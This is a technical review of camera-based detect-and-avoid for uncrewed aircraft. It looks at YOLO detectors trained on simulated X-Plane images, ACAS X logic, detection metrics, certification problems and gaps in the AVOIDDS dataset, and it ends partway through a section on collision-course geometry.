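# YOLO Aircraft Detectors Trained on Simulated Images: Assurance Problems in Safety-Critical Aviation

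## Camera-based collision avoidance, YOLO detectors and design assurance

Detect and avoid (DAA) is the function that finds other aircraft and chooses a manoeuvre to stay clear of them. On a crewed aircraft, the pilot does much of this by looking out of the window. An aircraft with no pilot on board needs another way to see traffic. One proposal is to send camera images to a YOLO ("You Only Look Once") neural network, which marks objects of known types in a single pass over each image. Researchers have trained such networks largely on pictures from flight simulators, which can produce any weather, place and approach geometry and label each picture automatically. It is harder to determine whether a network trained this way is good enough to keep two aircraft apart, and how to prove it to a certification authority.

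### What a camera adds

Collision avoidance is the last of several layers of protection. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) puts airspace design and flight planning first, followed by air traffic control instructions. In less structured airspace, such as the circuit around an airfield without a control tower, pilots have to look for each other and keep clear. US regulations set out this "see and avoid" duty in 14 CFR 91.113. Automatic systems act mostly in the final minute before a potential collision.

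See and avoid is not a strong barrier against mid-air collisions, but it is the only one against some aircraft. Katz and colleagues give a mid-air collision rate for US general aviation of about one in 4 million flight hours, some 160 times the rate for jet transports. They attribute the difference partly to reliance on eyesight, along with dense traffic near airports and the lack of avoidance equipment in small aircraft.

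Airliners detect each other by radio. A transponder replies to an interrogation with a coded signal giving the aircraft's identity and altitude. The interrogating aircraft calculates the range from the delay of the reply, and a much rougher bearing from the signal's amplitude and phase. With ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast), an aircraft periodically broadcasts its own satellite-derived position, but a collision avoidance system must still check that position by interrogation before using it. Both methods depend on equipment in the other aircraft, which gliders and ultralights may not have. AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, expects older and smaller aeroplanes without transponders or ADS-B to share the airspace for years, perhaps decades, and wants remote pilots and drone makers to remain responsible for avoiding them.

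The aircraft carrying the avoidance system is called the ownship, and the aircraft it must avoid is the intruder. An intruder that neither broadcasts its position nor answers interrogation is non-cooperative, so the ownship has to sense it. Radar can do this and measures range directly, but it may be too large or heavy for a small drone, or need too much power. For this reason, according to Ghosh (2022), in *Vision-based Aircraft Detection and Tracking for Detect-and-Avoid*, small drones rely mainly on cameras and ADS-B. A camera is light and uses little power, but it cannot see through cloud. A single image also shows direction but not distance, because a small aircraft nearby and a large one far away can fill the same few pixels. Designers cannot rule out non-cooperative intruders, since the industry standard for uncrewed aircraft up to 25 feet across and slower than 100 knots, *Standard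 Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements*, assumes a mix of cooperative and non-cooperative traffic.

### From image to manoeuvre

Much of the evidence on simulator-trained detectors comes from two Stanford research systems that share one design. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) used a YOLOv5 network. *AVOIDDS* (Smyers, Katz and colleagues, 2023) used a YOLOv8 network and published its images and simulator as a benchmark. At each time step, the camera takes an image and the detector draws a box around any aircraft in it. A perception system uses the detection to estimate the intruder's position and motion. The controller uses that estimate to select an advisory: climb, descend, or "clear of conflict", which means carry on. The ownship moves, the view changes, and the process repeats with the next image. A closed-loop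 test runs this whole loop, rather than scoring the detector on a fixed set of images.

The controller in the Corso system needs five quantities: whether an intruder is present, its relative altitude, its relative vertical rate, the previous advisory, and the time left before the two aircraft lose horizontal separation. The camera supplies only the first. Once the network has detected an intruder, the ownship "interrogates" it for the rest, and the Smyers simulator works in much the same way. But only a cooperative aircraft answers an interrogation, so the simulations test whether a camera detects an aircraft and then give the controller information that a non-cooperative aircraft would not provide. This is a fair simplification for studying missed detections, but a deployed system would have to estimate range and closing time from a series of bounding boxes, which would introduce further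 errors.

The controller at the end of the chain is older and better understood. TCAS, the system that large airliners must carry today, works by if-then rules: extend both flight paths in a straight line and, if they pass too close too soon, pick a climb or a descent. Its successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a table of numbers that its designers compute in advance. For vertical manoeuvres they describe an encounter by relative altitude, the vertical rates of the two aircraft, the previous advisory and the time to loss of horizontal separation. They cut each variable into steps. They attach a very large cost to a collision and small costs to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. Then they work backwards from time zero. For a state s and an action a, the table entry is

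Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

where C is the immediate cost, P is the probability that action a leads from s to the next state s′, the sum runs over all next states, and the minimum runs over the actions a′ available there. Entries at one second need only the entries at zero seconds, entries at two seconds need those at one, and so on outwards. The probabilities allow for an intruder that does not fly straight and a pilot who responds late. In the small version that Corso and colleagues built, the ownship can climb at 8 metres per second, descend at 8, or do nothing. Its vertical rate receives a random nudge of half a metre per second, up or down, one time in five. An ordinary desktop processor solves the whole problem in under a minute.

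The optimisation is done before flight. In flight, the system looks up the current state, interpolates between neighbouring entries and issues the action with the best score. If the sensor data leave the state uncertain, it first averages the entries over the possible states, weighted by their probability. The resulting policy can look odd. If the intruder is near the ownship's altitude and there is still time, waiting often scores best, because a few more seconds will show whether the intruder will pass above or below. If a collision is so close that no manoeuvre can prevent it, issuing no advisory scores best.

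ACAS Xu is the version for uncrewed aircraft, and it can also command turns. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) lists seven state variables for the turn logic and five advisories: clear of conflict, and weak or strong turns to either side. Regulators have already accepted this type of controller, since ACAS Xa, the airliner version, has a published standard and an FAA order on how manufacturers should implement it. Uncrewed aircraft are following, and AVweb reports that Reliable Robotics has finished FAA-contracted flight tests of a DAA system built on ACAS X around the airport at Hollister, California. The Stanford controllers are only loosely modelled on ACAS X, but the new parts of their systems are the camera and the network that supply the table's inputs.

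### Encounter models and near misses

Engineers estimate the safety of such a chain with an encounter model, since they can't wait for collisions to measure it. An encounter model is a probability distribution over the paths of two aircraft that come close to each other. The models behind ACAS X were built from nine months of radar tracks from across much of the continental United States. One part of such a model gives the starting positions and speeds, and another describes how these change over time, so a computer can draw as many encounters as the tester has the resources to simulate.

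The usual measure of failure is the near mid-air collision, or NMAC. Katz and colleagues define it as an approach to within 500 feet (about 152 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (about 30 metres) vertically, and put the chance that an NMAC is an actual collision below one in ten. The risk ratio, which regulators accept internationally as a safety metric, is the probability of an NMAC with the collision avoidance system divided by the probability without it. Smyers and colleagues use the same distances as Katz and colleagues, but Corso and colleagues use 100 metres horizontally and 50 vertically. Their zone is narrower and taller, so NMAC counts from the Smyers and Corso studies are not directly comparable.

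Both Stanford encounter models are far simpler than the radar-based ones. The two aircraft fly straight at constant horizontal speed, roughly head-on, for 50 seconds, with the closest approach at 40 seconds. Every encounter ends in an NMAC if the ownship does nothing, so the share that still end in an NMAC with collision avoidance is the risk ratio for that set. The set therefore contains no encounters that would have ended safely on their own, which are the ones where a needless manoeuvre could do harm.

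### How a YOLO detector works

Before the network processes a camera image, software resizes it, commonly to 640 by 640 pixels. If the original image was 1,920 pixels wide, an aircraft that spanned 12 pixels now spans 4.

The original YOLO design, described in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon et al., 2015), divides the picture into a grid and makes each cell responsible for detecting any object whose centre falls inside it. Each cell outputs a probability for each type of object and a fixed number of candidate boxes. Each box consists of five numbers: two for its centre, two for its width and height, and a confidence score. The training target for this score is the probability that the box contains an object multiplied by the overlap between the box and the object's true outline, or zero if the cell is empty. *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (Terven and Cordova-Esparza,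 2023) gives the original dimensions as a 7-by-7 grid with two boxes per cell, which makes 98 candidates per picture regardless of how many objects it shows. Later versions use finer grids at several scales and produce thousands of candidates.

YOLOv5 outputs a separate objectness score for each box, which is the network's confidence that the box contains an object of any kind. These scores are not necessarily accurate probabilities. Only testing can show whether 80% of the boxes that score 0.8 contain an object.

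Ordinary software outside the network then discards every box with a score below the confidence threshold and removes duplicates, because the network usually produces several overlapping boxes for one aircraft. The standard procedure for removing duplicates, non-maximum suppression (NMS), keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the remaining boxes. The online demonstration that Ultralytics, the company behind YOLOv5 and YOLOv8, provides for a newer model starts with a confidence threshold of 0.25 and an overlap limit of 0.50. A person chooses these two numbers; they are not learned in training. Adjusting them can reduce missed aircraft but increase false detections, or the reverse, without any change to the network.

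Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026), in *YOLO26 vs. YOLOv8*, point out that NMS can delete a real object that is close to another. In a DAA system, it could delete one of two aircraft that appear near each other in the image. Its running time also grows with the number of candidate boxes, which is a drawback in avionics, where developers have to show that software always finishes on time.

The version number matters less for safety than the volume of YOLO literature might suggest, but readers need it to know what has been tested. YOLOv5, from 2020, starts from preset box shapes called anchors and uses the objectness score. YOLOv8, from 2023, has neither. YOLO26, from early 2026, adds a second output stage that learns to give exactly one box per object. Oguine and colleagues write that YOLO26 eliminates NMS altogether. According to the Ultralytics documentation, however, the network has both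 output stages, and the software uses the older one, with NMS, by default because it is more accurate. YOLO27 is an unreleased preview. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2025) describes its larger models as a change of architecture and its benchmark figures as preliminary.

The current Ultralytics library offers a "YOLOv5u" without objectness scores and cannot load models from the original YOLOv5 code, which Corso and colleagues used. The name "YOLOv5" is therefore not enough to specify a detector. An assurance case also has to fix the trained parameters, the software version, the input size, both thresholds and the duplicate-removal setting. If any of these changes, the earlier test results are for a different detector.

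### Overlap, precision, recall and mAP

Testers usually decide whether a predicted box is correct by its intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. A common requirement is an IoU of at least 0.5. This requirement is stricter for small objects than for large ones, because the same error in pixels lowers their IoU more. If the true box is 40 pixels square and a predicted box of the same size is 2 pixels to one side, the IoU is 1,520/1,680, or about 0.90. If both boxes are 4 pixels square, the same shift gives an IoU of 8/24, or about 0.33, and the tester records a miss and a false detection even though the detector found the aircraft.

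Suppose a test set contains 100 aircraft, and the detector finds 90 of them and draws 5 boxes around things that are not aircraft.

Precision = 90 / (90 + 5) = 0.947

Recall = 90 / 100 = 0.90

Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of aircraft in the images that the detector finds. With a lower confidence threshold, the same network might find 95 of 100 aircraft and draw 30 false boxes. Recall would rise to 0.95 and precision would fall to 95/125, or 0.76. By comparison, the baseline network of Corso and colleagues had a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.38 on 1,000 simulated validation images. For every 100 aircraft, it found 38 and drew about 11 false boxes.

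Mean average precision (mAP) does not depend on a single confidence threshold. The tester sweeps the threshold from high to low and plots precision against recall. The area under the curve is the average precision for one type of object, and mAP is the mean over all types. If "aircraft" is the only type, the two are the same. mAP50 uses an IoU requirement of 0.5, while the stricter mAP50:95 averages over ten requirements from 0.5 to 0.95, so a detector can have two quite different mAPs on the same pictures.

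The stricter score, mAP50:95, falls sharply when objects are small. Oguine and colleagues trained the largest YOLO26 model on ordinary photographs and got a score of 0.635. On VisDrone, a set of drone photographs where more than three quarters of the objects are small, the score was 0.224. Crowding and occlusion account for some of that drop, but the result is still relevant to collision avoidance because distant aircraft also appear small in the image.

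A more basic problem is that mAP, which is calculated from the area under the whole precision-recall curve, does not determine the precision or recall at the single confidence threshold the detector uses in flight.

### Design assurance without lines to trace

Aviation engineers decide how much evidence a piece of equipment needs by classifying the effect of a function's failure as catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor, or no safety effect. The class determines the design assurance level (DAL), from A for a function whose failure could be catastrophic down to E for one whose failure has no safety effect. A DAL sets the degree of rigour that developers must apply and document, and doesn't measure how well the equipment works. For software, much of that rigour is traceability, which means that developers must link each requirement to particular code, link all code to a requirement, and confirm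 the links with tests. At level A, the tests must also exercise every decision in the code and show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself.

The YOLOv5 network in the Corso system has 7.2 million trainable parameters, and the YOLOv8 network in the Smyers system has 11.2 million. The code that runs them is mostly repeated multiplication and addition, and it executes in much the same way whether the picture shows a glider or an empty sky. A modest set of test images could therefore exercise nearly all of the code and reveal almost nothing about which aircraft the network misses. That depends on the parameters, which an optimisation procedure, rather than an engineer, set by reducing errors on a set of examples. A developer can write the requirement "detect a white glider against cloud at 800 metres", but cannot trace it to a line of code or an identifiable group of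 parameters.

The ACAS X table also contains numbers that nobody wrote by hand, but its axes are a handful of physical quantities, so a reviewer can pick a geometry and check the entry. A 640 by 640 pixel colour image has over 1.2 million input values, too many to lay out as a table. Katz and colleagues treat the acceptance of ACAS X as a significant step for regulators and say that neural networks will require new regulatory processes. The European regulator EASA and the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been trying to write these processes.

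The case for a learned detector therefore has to rest on its data and its measured behaviour. The training data needs to cover the conditions the detector will meet in flight. Corso and colleagues drew all their training images from the airspace around one airport, Palo Alto, while Smyers and colleagues used four US regions and six kinds of cloud, all in daytime hours on 1 January. The data also needs to resemble real images, but both sets come from the same flight simulator, X-Plane 11, and Smyers and colleagues leave the sim-to-real gap, the change in performance between simulated and real images, for further investigation. The measurements need to show how errors affect the avoidance manoeuvre. A miss at long range may not matter if the detector finds the aircraft in the next frame, and a miss in the last second makes no difference because it is too late for a climb or descent to help.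 Misses matter most in the short period between, when there is just enough time to get out of the way, but precision, recall and mAP count them the same as any others.

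## How the simulated training images are made

Both Stanford data sets come from programs that place two aircraft in the X-Plane 11 flight simulator, save the view from one of them, and calculate where the other, the intruder, appears in the image. The programmer chooses the intruder's distance, appearance and background. Developers usually test the detector on images from the same program, so these choices affect its test score as well as its training.

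### From a random position to a labelled picture

For each image in AVOIDDS, Smyers and colleagues first draw the ownship's position at random, within 5 km east or west and 5 km north or south of a reference point near an airport, and up to 1 km above or below that point. Every heading is equally likely. Pitch and roll vary around level flight, so the horizon is often tilted.

The program then randomly picks the intruder's distance, its heading, and its direction from the camera, anywhere within the field of view. It also sets the clouds and the time of day. It sends these commands to the simulator through a free NASA interface. AmeriGEOSS's *ARC Code TI*, a catalogue entry for this tool, describes it as a way to control aircraft in X-Plane over a network, read back their state and generate views out of the window. X-Plane renders the scene, and the program saves the picture with its settings.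 Testers can later use those settings to score a detector on, for example, overcast images alone.

Nobody has to draw the box by hand, because X-Plane reports the exact positions of both aircraft and the camera. The Stanford papers do not print their calculation. The standard one, for an ideal lens, takes a point on the intruder, subtracts the camera's position and rotates the result into the camera's own axes. This gives the point's distance X to the right of the camera, Y below it and Z ahead of it. The point appears in the image at

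u = u₀ + f · X / Z

v = v₀ + f · Y / Z

where u₀ and v₀ are the coordinates of the image centre and f is the focal length in pixels. The program can repeat this for the nose, tail, fin and wingtips, and the smallest upright rectangle around the results is the label.

The same geometry can be used to label real footage, though less exactly. Engineers at Acubed, an Airbus innovation centre, needed labelled runway images for an automatic landing system and concluded that manual labelling would not be enough. Acubed's *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing* explains that they calculated the labels from the aircraft's recorded position and attitude and from satellite images of the runways. Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, label real runway images in a similar way and warn that poor calibration or a passing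 cloud can make the labels wrong.

A simulator removes the calibration error, but it can still produce a box for an intruder hidden inside a cloud. The box is calculated from geometry, and Smyers and colleagues describe no check that the aircraft is visible. A detector that reports nothing in such an image would be marked as having missed the aircraft, although no camera could have captured it.

### Why developers simulate

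Pictures of real aircraft on a collision course are hard to get. *Bootstrapping Corner Cases* (Lyhs, Hinneburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that a drone with several cameras can photograph thousands of empty backgrounds in one flight, but encounters with crewed aircraft are rare, expensive to arrange and potentially dangerous. A simulator can produce pictures of near misses as easily as any others.

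Real flights also produce many similar images. Chigot and colleagues had real photographs from 27 US airports, but those from any one airport looked much alike because they showed the same runways from similar points on the approach. With X-Plane 12, they made images of 207 airports around the world and could choose the weather and time of day.

Rendering whole scenes requires modelling work and powerful hardware, so Lyhs and colleagues start from real photographs of land and sky and use a generative network to paint an aircraft into a small patch of each. This takes about half a second per image on a consumer graphics card. They tested the painted images with a YOLO detector trained only on real ones. Recall was 0.71, against 0.65 on real images, but precision fell from 0.87 to 0.54. The detector found the aircraft but often misidentified their type, probably because the painted aircraft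 had unnatural textures. Training the generative network took about 1,500 real pictures of airborne objects, so the method reduces the need for real encounters but does not remove it.

### The 2022 and 2023 recipes

Corso and colleagues made 10,000 simulated images set around Palo Alto, California. They trained YOLOv5s, a small version of YOLOv5, on these images for 200 epochs (passes through the images) with the software's default training settings. Each run took about 11 hours on a desktop processor.

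AVOIDDS is larger and more varied. Its 72,000 images are divided equally among six cloud settings (clear, high cirrus, scattered, broken, overcast and stratus), four regions (Palo Alto, Reno, Boston, and Oshkosh in Wisconsin) and three aircraft types (the Cessna Skyhawk, the twin-propeller King Air C90 and the Boeing 737-800). Every image is set on 1 January between 08:00 and 17:00 local time. Smyers and colleagues trained YOLOv8s, the small version of YOLOv8, on 64,800 of the images and kept 7,200 for testing. Training ran for 100 epochs and took 73 hours on one consumer graphics card.

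The 2023 detector had a recall of 0.907 on its test images, while the 2022 detector had 0.38. The two test sets probably differ a great deal in difficulty, so the gap may not be due to the extra data or the newer network. Corso and colleagues placed intruders "uniformly within the field of view", without giving a maximum distance. If that means uniformly by volume, seven eighths of the intruders are in the farther half of the viewing range, because the volume a camera sees grows with the cube of distance. AVOIDDS is instead weighted towards nearby aircraft.

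### How far away the intruders are

Smyers and colleagues draw the distance to the intruder from a gamma distribution, a lopsided bell curve that starts at zero and has a long tail. For the Cessna and the King Air it has a shape of 2 and a scale of 200 metres, which gives an average distance of 400 metres. For the larger 737 the shape is 3 and the average is 600 metres. The share of images beyond a distance r, with x = r / 200 m, is

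(1 + x) · e⁻ˣ for the Cessna and King Air

(1 + x + x²/2) · e⁻ˣ for the 737

At 1 km, x is 5. The formulas give 6 × 0.0067, or about 4%, for the two smaller aircraft and 18.5 × 0.0067, or about 12%, for the 737. Smyers and colleagues do not report these percentages, which are calculated here from their published parameters. They do list 26,944 images beyond 500 metres, which is close to the 26,800 or so that the formulas predict.

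By the same arithmetic, about 4,900 of the 72,000 images show an aircraft more than 1 km away, and only about 90 show one more than 2 km away. The middle of the speed range in the AVOIDDS simulated encounters is 65 metres per second. Two aircraft flying head-on at that speed close at 130 metres per second, so they cover the last kilometre in under 8 seconds and the last 400 metres in about 3. Nearly all the training images of small aircraft therefore show situations that leave very little time to detect the intruder, choose a manoeuvre and gain separation.

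### Test results by condition

Smyers and colleagues also trained a second YOLOv8s network, using only images from Palo Alto between 08:00 and 15:00 with clear skies, high cirrus or scattered cloud. The table compares this fair-weather model with the baseline, which was trained on the full set. The table omits the baseline's precision because it is at least 0.99 in every row.

| Test images | Baseline recall | Baseline mAP | Fair-weather precision | Fair-weather recall | Fair-weather mAP |
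|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.907 | 0.866 | 0.884 | 0.928 | 0.764 |
| Clear | 0.905 | 0.856 | 0.818 | 0.918 | 0.687 |
| High cirrus | 0.930 | 0.900 | 0.943 | 0.931 | 0.827 |
| Scattered | 0.923 | 0.887 | 0.952 | 0.936 | 0.841 |
| Broken | 0.921 | 0.888 | 0.934 | 0.936 | 0.826 |
| Overcast | 0.920 | 0.882 | 0.857 | 0.937 | 0.747 |
| Stratus | 0.846 | 0.783 | 0.829 | 0.912 | 0.684 |
| Palo Alto | 0.930 | 0.900 | 0.984 | 0.934 | 0.865 |
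| Boston | 0.922 | 0.885 | 0.819 | 0.938 | 0.722 |
| Oshkosh | 0.866 | 0.813 | 0.912 | 0.919 | 0.772 |
| Reno | 0.912 | 0.865 | 0.849 | 0.922 | 0.719 |
| Cessna Skyhawk | 0.844 | 0.750 | 0.880 | 0.867 | 0.643 |
| King Air C90 | 0.897 | 0.852 | 0.849 | 0.922 | 0.761 |
| Boeing 737-800 | 0.988 | 0.983 | 0.914 | 0.986 | 0.891 |
| Under 150 m | 0.983 | 0.979 | 0.914 | 0.997 | 0.909 |
| 150 to 500 m | 0.960 | 0.942 | 0.879 | 0.979 | 0.843 |
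| Over 500 m | 0.818 | 0.714 | 0.881 | 0.838 | 0.621 |
| 15:00 to 17:00 | 0.897 | 0.846 | 0.767 | 0.930 | 0.657 |

The baseline's overall recall of 0.907 depends heavily on the mix of aircraft. A third of the test images show a 737, which is large and, as an airliner, carries a transponder. Recall for the Cessna is 0.844, so the baseline misses about one in six. The row for distances over 500 metres is also weak evidence about long-range performance, because about four fifths of those aircraft are within 1 km, according to the gamma formulas.

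The baseline model performs worst on stratus clouds, with 185 misses in 1,200 images. The fair-weather model, which was trained without stratus images, found 91% of the aircraft in the same pictures, so at least 79 of the aircraft the baseline missed were visible enough for another network of the same design to find. Cloud may have hidden some of the others.

The baseline does worse in clear air than in any other condition except stratus. The fair-weather model's training included clear skies but not broken cloud, yet it does much better under broken cloud than in clear air. Smyers and colleagues did not expect this. They suggest that the intruder blends into the terrain more when the air is clear, or that clouds provide a paler background with more contrast, but they did not test either explanation. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that the weather pilots find easiest is also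 the easiest for the detector.

The fair-weather model was trained on 6,944 images, about a tenth as many as the baseline, so its lower mAP could come from less variety, fewer images, or both. Smyers and colleagues take it as evidence that developers need comprehensive training data, which is plausible, but a third network trained on 6,944 images drawn from all conditions would have separated the two effects. The 6,944 images may also include some of the test images, because the published proportions imply about 6,300 fair-weather images in the training set and about 7,000 in the whole data set.

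### When the narrower model misses fewer aircraft

The fair-weather model has higher recall than the baseline overall and in every row except the 737. Based on the published rates, the baseline missed about 670 aircraft on the 7,200 test images, and the fair-weather model missed about 520. The fair-weather model's recall is also higher at Boston, Reno and Oshkosh, where it had no training images, so any overlap between its training and test images would not explain the difference.

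The model with less training has a recall 0.021 higher, but this is not enough reason to prefer it, even if a miss is the dangerous error. Recall depends on the confidence threshold, and Smyers and colleagues do not give the threshold for either model. To find out which network misses fewer aircraft, a tester would have to compare their recall at the same rate of false boxes. The mAP figures are not a substitute, since mAP may also reward a tighter fit between the box and the aircraft. The difference in recall is also small. Corso and colleagues trained their baseline three times and report a margin of plus or minus 0.03 on its recall, whereas Smyers and colleagues describe a single training run for each model.

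The models differ much more in how many false boxes they draw. The baseline drew about 20 on the test set, and the fair-weather model about 880. Unfamiliar scenery and light mostly reduce the fair-weather model's precision, which falls from 0.984 at Palo Alto to 0.819 at Boston, while its recall hardly changes. At one image per second and these rates, the baseline would draw about 10 false boxes an hour and the fair-weather model about 440. Later software could filter out some of them, but waiting for several detections in a row before acting would also delay the response to real aircraft.

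Even the baseline's precision of 0.997 overstates its likely precision in flight, because every AVOIDDS image contains an intruder and most images in a real flight would not. If one image in a hundred showed an aircraft and false boxes appeared at the same rate per image as in the test, precision would be about 0.77 for the baseline and about 0.07 for the fair-weather model. The actual rate of false boxes on empty images could be higher or lower, and it can't be measured with this test set.

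The baseline had lower recall than the fair-weather model but fewer near mid-air collisions in the simulated encounters, so a model with higher recall on single images is not necessarily safer.

### Newer detectors on the same images

Smyers and colleagues published the images in May 2023 under a licence that allows anyone to reuse them, so researchers can compare detectors on the same data. *Aircraft Detection*, the page that accompanies Raza, Stansbury and Gharami's 2026 conference paper for the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), reports results for YOLOv9, YOLOv11 and DETR. DETR, the Detection Transformer, is a different kind of network that outputs a fixed number of boxes and does not need non-maximum suppression.

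| Detector | Precision | Recall | mAP as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8s (Smyers and colleagues) | 0.997 | 0.907 | 0.866 |
| YOLOv9 (Raza and colleagues) | 0.914 | 0.847 | 0.891 |
| YOLOv11 (Raza and colleagues) | 0.911 | 0.841 | 0.885 |
| DETR (Raza and colleagues) | 0.974 | 0.963 | 0.942 |

All three newer detectors have a higher mAP than the 2023 baseline, but YOLOv9 and YOLOv11 have lower precision and recall. This is probably because the mAP figures use different overlap requirements. Raza and colleagues give separate mAP50:95 scores of 0.633 for YOLOv9 and 0.643 for YOLOv11, so their headline figures must use a more lenient measure, presumably mAP50. Smyers and colleagues do not say which measure they used, but a detector with a recall of 0.907 at a precision of 0.997 should have an area of at least 0.90 under the corresponding precision-recall curve. Their mAP is only 0.866,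 so it is probably mAP50:95. If so, YOLOv9 and YOLOv11 scored far below the baseline on the same measure. The YOLO version is unlikely to be the cause, because differences in image size or training settings could easily produce such a gap.

DETR's recall is a more convincing improvement. On 7,200 images, DETR would miss about 270 aircraft instead of 670, but it would produce about 185 false boxes instead of 20. YOLOv9 also runs about 2.5 times as fast as DETR, which matters on a small aircraft with limited computing power.

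The test images show the same three aircraft models, in the same four regions and on the same date, as the training images. A network can therefore score higher by learning how X-Plane draws a King Air, which would not help it detect a real one. The scores are useful for rejecting weak designs, since a detector that misses simulated Cessnas at 300 metres is unlikely to do well in flight, but they are weak evidence for choosing between good designs.

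### What the images leave out

Smyers and colleagues say they cannot guarantee coverage of all the conditions an aircraft will meet. Readers can identify more specific gaps in coverage from their description of the generator.

The dataset has no night images because the simulated times end at 17:00. A few images show dusk, since the Sun sets before then in Boston and Oshkosh on 1 January. Flight simulators can produce night scenes, and Chigot and colleagues made 5,000 night images with X-Plane 12. The fixed date also excludes the landscapes and light of other seasons. At noon on 1 January the Sun is about 30 degrees above the horizon at Palo Alto and lower in the other three regions, so no image shows a scene under a high summer Sun. The weather settings vary only the clouds, with no mention of rain, falling snow or fog.

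Glare is harder to judge because Smyers and colleagues do not explain how X-Plane renders it or report results for it separately. Some images must face the Sun, since the winter Sun is low and the headings are random. They also describe no step that adds sensor noise, blur from vibration or the dirt that will collect on the lens of a working aircraft's camera, so the detector learns from clean renders.

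Birds do not appear in the description, although a distant bird and a distant aircraft can both be a few dark pixels. *SimD3* (2026), a synthetic data set for detecting drones, includes birds as distractors. Without birds or empty skies in the test images, the false-box figures for AVOIDDS detectors cover only part of what could set off a false alert.

The most serious omission in AVOIDDS may be in its choice of intruders. It contains no gliders or ultralights, the aircraft for which a camera matters most. It also has no helicopters, balloons or paragliders, all of which Lyhs and colleagues included in their painted images. Its smallest aircraft, the four-seat Cessna, is already the one the baseline misses most often.

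## Coverage of the field of view and of distance

"Coverage" can mean three things in a camera-based DAA system. Sky coverage is the part of the sky the ownship's cameras capture. Image coverage is the part of the image where intruders appear in the training set. Encounter coverage is the range of approach geometries included in the tests. A training set can have aircraft in every part of the frame even though the ownship's only camera points forward and most of the sky is out of view.

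The *A18 Final Report* (2021) from ASSURE, a university alliance that does drone research for the FAA, describes simulations of how sensor characteristics affect a drone's ability to stay well clear of other aircraft. Range and field of view had the greatest effect, ahead of update rate and latency.

### How many pixels an intruder fills

For an ideal lens, the width of an aircraft in the image is

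w = f · W / R

where W is the wingspan, R is the range and f is the focal length in pixels. An image N pixels wide with a horizontal view of angle A has a focal length of (N/2) / tan(A/2). The Stanford papers do not give the angle of their simulated camera, so the figures here assume 60 degrees and a network input 640 pixels wide. The focal length is then 320/0.577, or 554 pixels. A Cessna Skyhawk, with a wingspan of 11 metres, is about 6 pixels wide at 1 km and 3 pixels wide at 2 km. From the front it is less than 3 metres tall, so at 1 km its height is under 2 pixels.

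The next table follows a Cessna that approaches head-on at a closing speed of 130 metres per second, typical of the AVOIDDS encounters.

| Time to closest approach | Range | Width in the network input |
|---|---|---|
| 40 s | 5.2 km | 1.2 pixels |
| 20 s | 2.6 km | 2.3 pixels |
| 10 s | 1.3 km | 4.7 pixels |
| 5 s | 650 m | 9.4 pixels |
| 2.5 s | 325 m | 18.8 pixels |

The aircraft's width in the image doubles each time the remaining time halves, so it stays tiny for most of the encounter and then grows quickly. Corso and colleagues acknowledge that the intruder may be too small to detect at the start of their encounters.

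The number of pixels needed depends on the detector. In *Demonstrating ViSafe*, Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues (2025) flight-tested a camera-only avoidance system for small drones. Two of its cameras feed a detector called AirTrack, which they estimate needs 14 pixels across an intruder's frontal diagonal for a 95% chance of tracking it. With their lenses, this gives a reliable range of 287 metres for a six-rotor drone and 525 metres for a larger fixed-wing drone. In their head-on tests, these ranges left 14 and 13 seconds to react, respectively.

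The 14 pixels were probably counted in the camera's original image, at twice the resolution of the network's input, so the network would receive about 7. Kapoor and colleagues give the input height as 1,024 pixels and the vertical field of view as 48 degrees, which implies a focal length of about 1,150 pixels, but their range figures imply about 2,285. On the assumed 640-pixel input, a Cessna is 7 pixels wide at 870 metres, less than 7 seconds before a head-on collision at 130 metres per second.

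### Wide view, fine detail and computing load

With a fixed number of pixels, a wider field of view means fewer pixels on each aircraft. The table shows this trade-off for a 640-pixel input and the number of cameras needed to cover 220 degrees with no overlap.

| Horizontal view per camera | Cessna at 1 km | Cessna at 2 km | Cameras for 220 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 degrees | 3.5 pixels | 1.8 pixels | 3 |
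| 60 degrees | 6.1 pixels | 3.0 pixels | 4 |
| 30 degrees | 13.1 pixels | 6.6 pixels | 8 |

Each extra camera adds an image for the network to process at every time step. A larger input also takes more computing time. Doubling its width and height doubles the aircraft's width in pixels but quadruples the number of pixels the network must process. A larger input helps only if the camera recorded the extra detail.

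Another remedy is tiling, in which the software cuts a large picture into pieces and runs the detector on each one at full resolution. A 4K picture, 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, needs 24 tiles of 640 by 640, so four such cameras need 96 network runs per time step. The real number is higher because the tiles have to overlap, or an aircraft on a boundary would appear as two fragments.

Kapoor and colleagues reduce computation in two ways. Their drone carries six cameras with a combined view of 220 by 48 degrees, but the detector runs on video from only two of them, at 8 frames per second, so it searches less of the sky than the cameras cover. A second network then examines only small crops around the most promising detections, so it misses any aircraft that the initial search ranks too low. They also chose a network that outputs a map of likely object centres, because they consider it better for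 tiny objects than detectors with preset box shapes, which include YOLOv5 but not YOLOv8.

If update rate matters less than range and field of view, as ASSURE found, a developer could also search the tiles in rotation. At a closing speed of 130 metres per second, a 2-second rotation reduces detection range by up to 260 metres. That may be worthwhile if it allows the system to detect aircraft a kilometre farther away.

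### Collision-course aircraft hardly move in the picture

If two aircraft fly straight at constant speed and will collide in T seconds, their separation after t seconds is p₀ · (1 − t/T), where p₀ is the starting separation vector. This vector shrinks steadily to zero without changing direction, so the intruder stays at a constant bearing from the ownship and slowly appears larger.

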